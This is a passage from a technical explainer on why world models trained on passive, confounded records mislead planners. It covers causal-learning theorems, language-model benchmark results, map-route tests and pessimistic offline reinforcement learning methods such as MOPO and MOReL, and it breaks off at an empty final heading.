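Using the formula requires knowing δ, which is a maximum over every action in every state, including actions nobody ever took there. At the junction where every driver brakes, the model's error for continuing could be anything from 0 to 1, however long the log. The bound from Arumugam and colleagues has the same limitation because it requires n samples of every combination of state and action, and it is infinite if any combination has none.

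A test on held-out records instead measures the average error over the situations and actions that the drivers chose. Suppose a model is perfect for 999 out of 1,000 equally common combinations and completely wrong for the last one. Its average error is 0.001. An engineer who used that figure in the formula would calculate a safe horizon of 33 steps, but the worst-case error is 1 and the guaranteed horizon is 2 steps. If the wrong combination also leads to a high predicted reward, the planner will find it.

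When hidden information influenced the recorded actions, tests on the records can't reveal the model's errors, even for common actions. The hospital's model passes every test on the doctors' records, yet it predicts 90% for the effect of discharging everyone when the true figure is 65%, an error of 0.25.

Even without hidden information, bounding the worst case takes a lot of data. Suppose a model predicts that an action never causes a crash. To rule out a true risk of 1% with 95% confidence, an engineer needs about 300 independent trials of that action in that situation, all without a crash. Ruling out a risk of 0.1% takes about 3,000. A driving log contains that many trials only for actions that drivers often take.

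## Whether more passive data can teach a model what causes what

More data of the same kind does not fix several of the errors described so far. The partial model of FuzzyBear overrates hugging even with unlimited records, and where people always respond to a situation in the same way, a model that ignores the action can fit their records perfectly. Yet language models, which learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote, answer many causal questions correctly. Researchers therefore disagree about the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger models trained on more data with a simple prediction loss will become generally competent. Sceptics expect such models to remain wrong about which parts of the world affect which, while optimists expect these mistakes to fade as the data become broader.

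### Shorts, ice cream and the weather

The sceptics' standard example is a man who wears shorts and buys ice cream mostly when the sun shines. A model sees his clothes and his purchases but not the weather. Suppose that on sunny days he wears shorts with probability 0.9 and buys ice cream with probability 0.8, and that on cloudy days both probabilities are 0.1. The shorts themselves have no effect on his appetite. In a town where 80% of days are sunny,

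P(sun | shorts) = (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.97

P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.97 × 0.8 + 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.78

The table adds a town where only 10% of days are sunny, and a data set with equally many days from each town.

| | Buys ice cream when he has chosen shorts | When he has chosen trousers | When someone else picks his clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny town | 78% | 32% | 66% |
| Cloudy town | 45% | 11% | 17% |
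| Both towns together | 72% | 16% | 42% |

A model fit to the combined data predicts 72% after shorts, which is wrong in both towns. Adding more towns changes the average, but no single figure can be right in every town. Sceptics conclude that varied data help only if the model also has information about which environment each record comes from, or if the new environment happens to have the same average weather as the training data.

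Labeling the records by town would correct the model's predictions but not its plans. A planner set the goal of selling ice cream in the sunny town would still compare 78% with 32% and hand out shorts, which would achieve nothing. The difference between the towns is a warning sign that something unrecorded affects the man's purchases, because if clothes alone determined them, the figure for shorts would be the same in both places. But the planner still could not tell from the records what handing out shorts would do.

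A model that predicted 66% in the sunny town regardless of what the man wore would give the right advice about shorts. But its forecasts would be less accurate than the confounded model's, so training for accurate prediction would favor the confounded model.

### What unlimited data cannot settle

Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, prove a general version of the sceptics' point for neural networks. They model a system with one network per variable. Each network receives the variable's direct causes and some random inputs, and a random input shared by two networks acts as a hidden common cause. They prove that these models can reproduce any system with finitely many discrete variables and no causal loops, including all the effects of interventions.

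They also prove that this flexibility is not enough. A model can match the observational data perfectly and still be wrong about interventions. For instance, a network in which wearing shorts causes a craving for ice cream can match every frequency recorded in the sunny town. This is possible for all systems except a set of measure zero, so a system picked at random would almost never be an exception. The result assumes perfect knowledge of the observational distribution, so it holds at any sample size and for a network of any size.

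Causal assumptions can supply what the data lack. If an engineer provides a diagram of which variables may affect which, and where hidden common causes may lie, an algorithm in the same paper checks whether the data determine a given effect and, if so, estimates it. But the diagram has to come from a source other than those data.

The theorem rules out learning causal effects from more records of the same variables under the same conditions. Scaling could still help, because a larger data set may also record new variables, such as the weather, or include days on which somebody chose the man's clothes by coin toss. Either addition would reveal that shorts have no effect. How many effects become identifiable as a real data set grows is an empirical question.

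### What text adds

Text differs from most passive data because it contains reports of controlled trials, warnings against mistaking correlation for causation, and causal facts, such as that the moon causes tides. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that language models learn regularities in how scientists describe causes, and that these regularities match the real causal structure because the writers understood it. Optimists add that most people also learned their science by reading. Sceptics reply that people start experimenting as babies, for example by dropping things, and that a model may reproduce explanations without using them when it acts.

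Learning both correlations and causes helps a model predict text. The fact that people in shorts buy more ice cream helps it predict stories about summer, and the fact that giving away shorts would not sell more ice cream helps it predict a report of a failed promotion. More text can therefore teach the model the causal fact without removing the correlation. However, a good score on causal questions does not show that a planner built on the model will use the causal fact rather than the correlation.

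Optimists also expect large models to infer hidden variables. Sunscreen, crowded beaches and ice cream go together, so a model could work out that something like sunshine connects them. Sceptics object that a model trained on fixed data can propose such a variable but can't confirm it. Which side is right depends on whether the data include proxies good enough to determine the effect, as with the frail patients in intensive care. A related argument is that larger models compress their data better, and that one common cause is a shorter description than many separate links. This works only if the data include enough of the common cause's other effects. If the data cover only shorts and ice cream, a direct link between the two is the shorter description.

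Finally, a little interaction may be enough to correct what passive training gets wrong, just as a few dozen hugs would reveal the true value of hugging. The correction requires records in which the action was chosen by the model or at random. If engineers only continue training on recent records with the same prediction loss, the model may replace an old correlation with a new one.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

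A model that has learned how to discover causal facts does not need to know them all in advance. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether an agent can learn how to discover them from passive data alone.

Their simplest task has five variables, A to E, with new causal links between them in each episode. The agent first gets five steps for experiments. In each step, it sets one variable to −4 or 4 and sees all five values before and after. It is then told which variable to maximise. The training records came from an expert that set every variable once, high or low at random, and then took the best action for the goal. The agent learned from these records by behavioural cloning and never acted during training.

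In the training records, D never influenced E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated through a common cause. In the tests, D was always part of the strongest influence on E. The agent still earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best action more closely than any of four simpler strategies. Two of these strategies used correlations, and two used rules of thumb, such as repeating whichever experiment had produced the highest value.

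The agent could not have learned from the records that D affects E, since in the records it never did. It had learned to try each variable, see what changes, and use the result. If setting D to 4 raises E a lot and the other experiments barely change it, this procedure selects D whatever happened in training. The theorem of Xia and colleagues does not rule this out, because the information about the new system comes from the agent's own experiments.

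The appendices to *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* describe when this worked. When the agent could only watch the variables instead of setting them, it did much worse, though still better than with no exploration at all. The agent also needed varied training data. The main experiment used 1,277 different causal structures. With 428, the agent coped less well with new structures, and with 195 it overfitted and did poorly.

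The researchers then tried a harder task with ten variables, five of which a cue marked as relevant. The agent learned to experiment only on the marked variables, even in combinations it had never seen marked together. In another task, the agent saw images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture, and received a reward for picking the object that was unique in one of these properties. It had to discover which property mattered by altering objects with a magic wand. It succeeded with new combinations of features, and with harder starting arrangements than any in the records. The agent also learned to predict written explanations of each result, and it learned the task less well without these explanations.

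### Explanations and language models

Explanations also helped when the data were completely confounded. In one version of the task, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. When the features were later separated, agents chose the object that was unique in whichever feature they had learned to predict explanations about.

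This supports the optimists, because a sentence in the training data identified the right rule when the rewards could not. It also means that the agents depended on their explanations being correct. The same rewards led to three different rules, and mistaken explanations would presumably have led to a mistaken rule just as readily.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They described the objects in words and gave the model four worked examples, in which only two of the three features ever mattered. The model could then handle games in which the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

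Examples from a more efficient expert were also less useful to learn from. In the main test, the expert always tried colour, then shape, then texture. In another test, it stopped as soon as it found the right feature. If games where texture was the answer were left out, the examples then never showed the expert trying texture or failing more than once. The model trained on these examples did drastically worse when texture was the answer.

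### What the records had to contain

Judea Pearl argued in 2018 that a system that only optimises some property of its observed data cannot learn more than associations. Lampinen and colleagues reply that passive data need not be observational, because it can include the results of experiments that other people ran. The internet contains many reports of trials, as well as descriptions of people debugging software by changing one thing at a time.

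Their agents had advantages that a planner trained on a driving log lacks. The records contained interventions, identified each one, and covered every variable. The expert did not use hidden information to choose its experiments, and by the time the expert pursued the goal, the agent had seen the experiments it needed to work out the right action. In the prize-or-frog problem, by contrast, the expert knew something that the model could not learn this way.

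The agents could also experiment in the new situation without penalty. A car can't find out whether a van will pull out by continuing a few times to see what happens, and a hospital would have to send some ill patients home to learn the effect of discharge this way. Even when experiments carry no penalty, the result is limited to small systems without feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues do not suggest that passive learning is as good as active learning.

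### What robust agents must have learned

Some optimists hope that a model will have to learn causes to become competent. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem of this kind for an agent that makes a single decision and receives a utility. The theorem assumes that the decision does not affect the parts of the environment that matter for the utility, just as choosing a coat does not affect the weather. It also assumes that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves.

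Suppose someone changes an agent's environment after training, for example by fixing a variable at some value, shifting it by a constant, or choosing at random between such changes. The agent is told of the change but gets no further training. If it still makes the best decision after every change of this kind, then for almost all environments its decisions contain enough information to calculate the entire causal diagram of everything that influences the utility, including all the probabilities. If its decisions are slightly worse than the best, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the calculation may miss weak causal links.

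The dog with the barometer shows how decisions can reveal a causal model. Suppose the dog has to go out immediately and can only choose whether to wear its coat. If the barometer reads low and nobody has touched it, the chance of sun is 0.18 and the dog is better off with the coat. If the dog knows that someone set the reading to low by hand, the chance of sun is 0.5 and it is better off without the coat. A dog that chooses correctly in both cases cannot be treating the barometer as a cause of the weather.

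An observer can work out the probabilities from the points at which the dog's decision switches. Suppose the dog sees an untouched low reading and knows that someone will make the sun shine with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. The chance of sun is then q + 0.18 × (1 − q). With the dog's rewards, the two choices are equally good when this chance is 3/7, which happens at q = 0.30. An observer who sees the dog switch at that point can solve the equation for the 0.18. The proof involves finding such switching points for many combinations of changes.

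Most planning falls outside the theorem, which covers only decisions that don't change the environment. Richens and Everitt expect they could drop this restriction. The bibliography of *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a paper that, judging by its title, extends the result to decisions that act through the environment ("even under mediation").

The theorem also supports the sceptics. If an agent this robust must have learned the causal structure, then training data that do not determine that structure cannot produce such an agent, whatever the training method. Richens and Everitt draw this conclusion themselves, using the example of a classifier trained on unlimited pairs of features and labels. Without further assumptions, the pairs do not show whether the labels cause the features or the features cause the labels, so the classifier isn't guaranteed to adapt when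 somebody changes one of them.

### What general agents must have learned

A second theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), applies to agents that do affect their environment. It assumes that the environment has fixed transition probabilities and finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach. The agent receives goals such as "reach this state, then take that action", which may combine up to n steps and offer alternatives. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

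The researchers show how to extract a world model from the agent's choices alone. Suppose they want to know how often a drawer opens when a robot pulls the handle. They give the robot a choice between two goals, one in which the drawer opens at most k times in n pulls and one in which it opens more often. The robot's first action commits it to one of them. If it switches from the second goal to the first when k reaches about 70 out of 100, the drawer opens about 70% of the time. For a transition with true probability P, the error of the extracted model is at most

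√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is 7.5 percentage points for an event with a probability of 50%, and 1.5 points for one with a probability of 1%. The bound for the rarer event is larger than its probability, so an agent can meet the standard even if its choices imply a crash risk of zero when the true risk is 1%. Richens and colleagues point out that their agents need not learn rare transitions. They also prove that an agent with only immediate goals need not have learned a world model.

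In their experiment, the extracted model's average error shrank as the agent became able to handle longer goals, even though the agent failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions. The agent had learned from records of random actions in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Because the actions were random, the data were free of confounding, so the experiment does not show what an agent would learn from confounded records.

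*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes several assumptions. The agent may choose at random and only has to perform well on average over a set of test goals. If its actions count as interventions, its choices are still enough to determine approximately what follows from do(a), though not in general what would have happened had it acted differently in the same case. When the agent sees only part of the state, performing well requires a memory that separates histories with different futures, but good performance no longer guarantees that anyone can extract the underlying transition probabilities.

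All of these theorems show that an agent that already performs well must have learned something about its environment. They do not show that passive training produces such an agent. The hospital's planner does badly when it discharges everyone, so the theorems do not apply to it. An engineer also cannot use passive records to establish that the theorems apply, because they require the agent to succeed when it chooses the actions. Nayebi adds that no such theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes situations that its goals never test. For example, an agent that has only ever had to brake at the junction can do so perfectly without having learned what happens if it continues.

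### Tests of current language models

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test. In one half of the benchmark, a model receives a causal question about a hidden system and may request data or interventions before answering. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 answered all 50 basic questions correctly, and several other models were close.

The other half gives the model a failing system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, with about 25 controls. The model has 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a repair. The descriptions sound realistic, but the researchers assign the controls' causal roles at random, so the model can't rely on information about greenhouses from its training data. A repair counts as successful if it achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement, and the model must also explain the cause. GPT-6 Astra met both requirements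 in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models were below 4%.

The next table gives the share of successful repairs, without the explanation, for six of the nine kinds of fault.

| What makes the fault hard | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confounded signal looks like the cause | 61% | 61% | 53% |
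| The records suggest moving a control the wrong way | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| A control improves the reported outcome but not the real one | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| Two controls work mainly together | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Two separate causes each need a repair | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| The treatment helps one group and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The figures for the two GPT models come from only six systems per fault, with three attempts each. Even so, these models often avoided misleading correlations once they could experiment, so such correlations were clearly not their main obstacle. They failed almost every time when the system had two separate causes, or when the treatment helped one group and harmed another. Chen and colleagues found that the strongest models usually tested the right controls but missed the right setting or combination, while most open-weight models tested a control that mattered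 on its own in fewer than half of the systems. The difficulty was mostly in deciding what to try, since a model that tried a working repair almost always recommended it.

How well a model answered causal questions poorly predicted how well it repaired systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96% of the basic questions correctly but almost never repaired a system, whereas GPT-6 Astra answered only 62% correctly and was the best at repairs. Astra's 62% may partly reflect the software around the model, since its score on the harder questions ranged from 41% to 77% depending on how the researchers organised its work.

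Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six models 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 came first with 64.6 out of 100. The scores are weaker evidence about causal knowledge because nobody knows the true answers. Another language model, GPT-5.4, graded each answer, half on whether it clearly stated each of its causal links and half on how well it covered a list of points for that question.

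Neither test can settle the dispute about passive data, because current language models are not purely passive learners. After learning to predict text, they usually undergo reinforcement learning, in which they produce answers or actions and the ones that score well are reinforced. Lampinen and colleagues expected this kind of training to produce more robust causal strategies than passive learning alone. Chinchilla had no reinforcement learning, so its success with the coloured objects is better evidence of what text alone can teach, but that task was far simpler than repairing a greenhouse. Testing the same model on the repair tasks before and after reinforcement learning would show how much each stage contributes.

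### Why the argument from text does not carry over to video

Driving footage contains few deliberate experiments and rarely includes an explanation of why the driver acted. The optimists' best argument therefore applies much less to video models. The results for robots and cars described earlier also give little support to scaling alone. For example, the robot model DreamDojo became worse at predicting failures after further training on successful demonstrations, and its larger version did worse than its smaller one.

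Adding a different kind of data helped more, as the crash clips did for driving models and the altered demonstrations did for robots. Both required someone to find or create records of what happens when things go wrong.

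## Testing a world model and planning with caution

Engineers usually test a predictor by fitting it to part of the records and measuring its error on the rest. This works for forecasting, but for planning it measures the wrong thing, because the same people chose the actions in both parts. The expected error in such a test is

Σ_h Σ_a p(h) × p(a | h) × error(h, a)

where h is the situation and p(a | h) is the behaviour policy. At the junction where every driver brakes, the error for continuing has a weight of zero. A planner that decides to continue relies entirely on a prediction that never entered the test.

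Where hidden information influenced the actions, the wrong model can even score better on the test. In FuzzyBear, a model that predicts a reward of 0.925 for hugging has a mean squared error of 0.11 on new hugs by the demonstrator who handles 95% of bears correctly, compared with 0.56 for a model that predicts the true effect, 0.25. An engineer who selects the model with the lower error will therefore choose the wrong one, and an agent that plans with it will enter the forest.

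### Accurate on the next turn, lost after a detour

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real rides, computed the shortest route between each pair, and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. The model learned to predict the next direction. On new pairs of start and end points, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible, and the next turn it rated most likely was legal almost every time.

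The researchers then added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one and let the model continue. The destination could always still be reached. They also trained models on shortest routes computed with randomly altered street lengths, and on random walks through the city. The table shows the share of valid routes.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% per step | 10% | 50% | 75% |
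|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 steps, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, roughly a third of routes include at least one. About the same share of routes failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

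The model trained on random walks probably handled detours because its training data included turns that no sensible driver would take. Model size does not explain the result, because the model trained on altered street lengths was just as large. That model was also trained on ten times as many routes as the one trained on plain shortest paths, yet it handled detours no better.

A test of single steps can miss such a fault, as a variant of Connect Four shows. Players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A model that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move unless that column is full. With 1,000 rows, its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore also tested whether a model allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same place. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model trained on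 shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. Yet a simple readout could recover the current intersection from the shortest-route model's internal state 91% of the time, so finding the right information inside a model does not show that the model uses it consistently.

A follow-up paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), trained a transformer on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems. The transformer learned to predict the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that fit its predictions. They found a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one law, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of one mass. The search recovered Newton's law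 every time for a model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

A model can predict the rest of an orbit without knowing the force involved, but planning how to deflect an asteroid requires knowing that force. The taxi detours are a closer parallel to planning than the orbit study, which tested what a model learns from extra training and involved no planner.

### When the planner is at fault

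A planner can also get poor results from the way it uses a good model. Planners often optimise a plan of H steps, carry out only the first K, and then plan again. Suppose H is ten, K is five, and each plan is scored by the robot's distance from the goal after step ten. A plan that waits for five steps and then hurries gets the same score as one that moves steadily to the same place. The robot may therefore wait, plan again and wait again, even though every prediction was correct.

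Vesessook and Yang's 2026 workshop paper, *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, found that scoring plans at a step the robot never reaches can make a usable model look bad. Scoring them at the last step carried out fixed the problem on two standard tasks, and adding up scores along the way largely fixed it on a broader set. On a deceptive navigation task, the best planner that gave each plan a single score succeeded in 26.5% of attempts. Planning through intermediate waypoints raised this to between 78.8% and 92.7%. Retrieving the nearest recording also worked well, so a high success rate on such a task does not prove that the world model is good.

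### Changing the action in a fixed situation

A test closer to planning gives the model the same situation twice with different actions. If it predicts the same video for braking and for continuing, it ignores the action, and an engineer can discover this without new data. But a model can use the action and still be wrong, as the FuzzyBear model is when it predicts 0.925 for hugging and 0 for running.

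Checking the predictions themselves requires carrying out the actions, as Xu and colleagues did with their altered demonstrations. The choice of action must not depend on anything missing from the model's inputs. If an agent hugs 20 bears without first looking at them, its average reward has a standard error of about 0.17. The predicted reward of 0.925 is about four standard errors above the true average of 0.25, so this small test would very probably expose the error.

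Testing actions one at a time can miss errors that appear only when actions are combined. In the barometer example, the mistake shows up only if the test includes pressing the button and then going for a walk. The test should therefore include the kinds of action sequences the planner would choose. It should also include failures, as the tests on real crashes did.

### Comparing policies

Planning requires a model that ranks policies correctly. The most direct test is to compare the model's ranking of several policies with their ranking by known results in the world. Counting the pairs in the right order can mislead, so a better measure is regret, the true value lost by choosing the model's top policy instead of the best one. In AvoidFuzzyBear, the model values hugging every bear at 0.925, staying home at 0.6 and running from every bear at 0, while the true values are 0.25, 0.6 and 0. Two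 of the three pairs are in the right order, but the planner still chooses hugging, for a regret of 0.35.

Such tests require results for policies unlike the recorded behaviour, which are hard to get. Radji and Maillard (2025), in *How Hard Is It to Confuse a World Model?*, developed a method that needs no new trials. They trained a small world model on random movements in a U-shaped maze, then searched for the smallest change to the model that would make it rank the worse of two policies above the better one. The search first succeeded after 165 steps with a barely trained model and after 1,506 with the best-trained model. The altered version of the best-trained model differed from the original mainly at the walls, where it allowed a shortcut.

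An engineer could use this search to find which predictions a decision depends on, then check those predictions in the real world. The search compares a model only with other models, so a confounded model's ranking of policies may be hard to reverse and still be wrong.

### Comparing predicted and actual returns

The final test is to carry out the plan and compare its predicted return with its actual return. In *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019) plotted both for a simulated running robot after five episodes of training. As the search proceeded, it found plans with high predicted rewards that the robot did not receive. A penalty on unfamiliar movements reduced the gap and led to better plans.

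Smith and Winkler showed that some gap between predicted and actual reward is normal even for an unbiased model, so an engineer should compare its size with what chance would produce for the number of plans compared. The absence of a gap can also mislead, because an agent that undervalues the forest stays home and receives exactly the reward it predicted. Testing a few plans that the planner rejected would reveal this kind of error.

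### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Most cautious planners rely on pessimism, and two methods from 2020 are the origin of much of this work. The simpler one, by Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replaces the predicted reward with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u measures uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The method has a guarantee if u is large enough. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that no policy's total exceeds 1/(1 − γ). If the predicted probabilities of the next state are off by a total variation distance d, the expected value from the next step onwards is off by at most d/(1 − γ). Discounting this by one step gives an error of at most

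γd / (1 − γ)

If λ = γ/(1 − γ) and u is at least as large as d for every state and action, the penalty covers the largest possible overestimate at every step, so the penalised return never exceeds the true return. A planner that maximises the penalised return therefore maximises a lower bound on the true return.

This guarantee requires a large penalty. With γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so a possible error of one percentage point reduces the reward by 0.99, almost the largest reward available. Like the safe horizon, the guarantee also requires an upper limit on the model's true error, which passive data can't supply. Yu and colleagues assume such a limit in their proof and use an estimate in practice.

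The usual estimate comes from an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the networks' disagreement as a measure of the model's uncertainty due to limited data. Suppose three networks are trained on data from the junction where every driver brakes. All three predict a 1% risk of a crash for braking, which gives it a value of −0.2. They have no data on continuing, and they predict risks of 0%, 2% and 10% for it. The corresponding values are 1, 0.6 and −1, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.86.

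A planner that uses the mean continues, although the true value of continuing is −3. With the standard deviation as u and λ = 1, the penalised estimate of that value falls to −0.66, and the planner brakes. The penalty works here because the networks generalise differently. If all three had predicted no risk, the planner would have continued.

### Ending the plan where knowledge ends

The other 2020 method, *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair counts as known only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be below a set limit. Any unknown pair leads to an added state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and which gives a large negative reward at every step. The planner then searches this altered model as usual.

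The loss from limited sampling provably shrinks to zero as the data grow. The remaining loss depends on how soon the best policy would take an unknown action. If it never does, the planner can find a policy almost as good. If it does so immediately, even unlimited data from the same people may not help. A gradual penalty is more flexible because, unlike HALT, it lets a policy take one uncertain action and then return to familiar states.

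Newer methods build on both ideas. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines a MOPO penalty with a standard training algorithm and applies it to real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulated experience in a state like HALT, but gives that state a reward of zero instead of a large negative reward.

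### Using uncertainty without pessimism

Pessimism can make an agent miss better actions when the recorded behaviour was poor. Suppose the records cover only one slot machine, which pays out half the time, and the agent could also play a second machine that nobody has tried. With a strong enough penalty, the agent always plays the first machine, even if the second pays out every time.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, train an agent without a penalty. Their method, NEUBAY, treats each of 100 networks as a possible version of the world. It picks one network for each simulated run and trains the agent to do well on average across the networks. The agent remembers what has happened during the run, so it can try an unknown slot machine and return to the familiar one if the results are bad. This is sensible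 with slot machines but less so when one bad trial means a crash.

NEUBAY still uses disagreement between its networks to decide when to end simulated runs, stopping each one as soon as the disagreement exceeds any found in the recorded data. Many runs continued for 64 to 512 steps, far longer than in most earlier methods. Ending runs sooner, with a stricter limit, reduced the average score from 80.1 to 22.5 on a standard set of simulated walking and running tasks.

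This seems to contradict the evidence that short plans limit exploitation. The explanation is that NEUBAY's short runs do not ignore later rewards. They replace them with a learned estimate of value:

predicted rewards for H steps + γ^H × estimated value afterwards

With γ = 0.99, the estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.13 after 200. If the estimate is much too high, a longer run through a fairly accurate model reduces the damage.

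On the same tasks, MOPO averaged 70.3, and VIPO, a recent pessimistic method, averaged 83.6. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality data sets and 5 of 7 medium-quality sets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. Adding a penalty helped greatly in some cases, such as one hopping task where it raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8, but strong penalties lowered the average.

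These scores probably overstate what any of the methods would achieve from recordings alone. Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each data set by testing policies in the true environment, which they note is common practice. An engineer with only a driving log has to choose λ and similar settings some other way.

### Learning to recognise bad predictions

Disagreement between the networks in an ensemble is only an indirect sign of error. *Reading the Room* (Aadithiyan, 2026) compared it with a signal inside a small world model that tracks how often the model's recent predictions have been poor. The ensemble recognised unfamiliar inputs almost perfectly, with a ranking score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance. In a test designed to separate repeated errors from unfamiliarity, the ensemble scored 0.55 and the internal signal scored 0.72. That test worked cleanly on only one of three tasks, so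 the internal signal's advantage is uncertain.

Another approach trains a separate network to estimate the error. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, gave a world model the actions from recorded robot attempts and compared the generated videos with the real ones. A second network learned from these comparisons to assign a score H to new videos, with higher values for less reliable ones. During training inside the world model, the robot's policy receives

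R̂ = (1 − αH) × R

so a success in an unreliable video earns less. On three groups of simulated tabletop tasks, average success rose from 48.7% to 63.7%. Most of this gain came from training in a world model at all, since the best competing method reached 60.9%. On a real robot, successes rose from 27 to 32 out of 40, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The second network learns only from recorded actions and their results. It can detect blurred objects or impossible movements, but a confounded prediction matches the recordings and so looks reliable.

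### Why agreement does not rule out confounding

Ensembles have the same limitation. Suppose each network learns the value of hugging in FuzzyBear from its own sample of n hugs by the 95% demonstrator. The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.33, so the predictions vary by about 0.33/√n around 0.925. With unlimited data, every network predicts 0.925, so the penalty for disagreement is zero even though the error is still 0.675.

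With limited data, a strong enough penalty would lower the value of hugging below 0.6 and keep the agent at home. The necessary λ is about 10 for 100 hugs, 100 for 10,000 and 1,000 for a million. An engineer would therefore have to become more cautious as the evidence accumulated, without any reason in the data to do so.

This does not contradict the guarantee for MOPO, which requires u to be at least as large as the true error. The confounded model predicts a teddy with probability 0.95 when the agent hugs, and the true probability is 0.5. The penalty would have to reflect this error of 0.45, but disagreement is zero. Similarly, hugging should not count as known in MOReL, however many hugs the records contain.

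Yu and colleagues estimate uncertainty in practice from the variance that the model predicts, which does not vanish when outcomes are random. With u equal to the standard deviation of 0.33 and λ = 1, hugging is worth 0.598, and the agent just stays home. This is the right choice only by luck, because the same penalty would keep the agent out of a forest where 95% of bears are friendly and hugging really is worth 0.925. With a perfect demonstrator, every recorded hug earns 1, so the variance is zero when the overestimate is largest.

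This kind of pessimism protects against thin data coverage but not against confounding. The worst-case bounds from Li and colleagues do protect against confounding, and backdoor adjustment removes the error it causes when the records include the variables needed for the adjustment.

### Replanning and staying close to recorded behaviour

Replanning after every step limits the damage from a wrong prediction if the error becomes visible in time. A car that drifts off its predicted path can correct its steering, but a hospital that has sent an ill patient home may not be able to undo the harm. Replanning also doesn't correct the mistaken belief that led to the decision.

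Engineers can also limit how far a plan departs from the recorded behaviour. Boney and colleagues subtract a penalty αE(s, a, s′), where E is low for transitions that resemble the training data and high for others. Adding this penalty to a planner that already used an ensemble raised the average return in a running task from 10,955 to 13,052, although results varied widely between runs. Other methods restrict the policy to actions like those in the data.

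Such a limit reduces the harm from confounding without correcting its cause. In the hospital example, discharging patients at random at the doctors' own rate of 58% leaves 70% well. A planner that may change that rate by at most ten percentage points raises it to 68%, which leaves 68.8% well. This loses 1.2 points, compared with 5 for discharging everyone, but the change is still in the wrong direction. The limit would also reduce the benefit of a correct model, so its value depends on how much reason there is to distrust the model.

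### Correcting the model through real interaction

If an agent can act in the world, it can test its own plans and retrain the model on the results. Boney and colleagues retrain after each episode. *COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) penalises disagreement while the agent practises inside the model, which keeps it away from unreliable predictions. In the real environment, the method adds a bonus for disagreement instead, so the agent collects data where the model is uncertain and the predicted reward is high. Adding this to existing methods almost halved the real experience they needed.

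Interaction corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates. An agent that overrates hugging goes to the forest, hugs bears and receives lower rewards than it predicted. But if an agent underrates the forest, it stays home and collects no evidence against its mistake. A bonus for disagreement between networks does not help if they all agree on the wrong value.

The correction can be very slow if the engineer mixes the new records with the old ones. Suppose the model has learned from 10,000 confounded hugs, and the agent now hugs every bear it meets. The average over all the records takes about 9,300 new hugs to fall below 0.6. An engineer who keeps the new records separate would see the problem after a few dozen of them.

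### Correcting the model through human judgement

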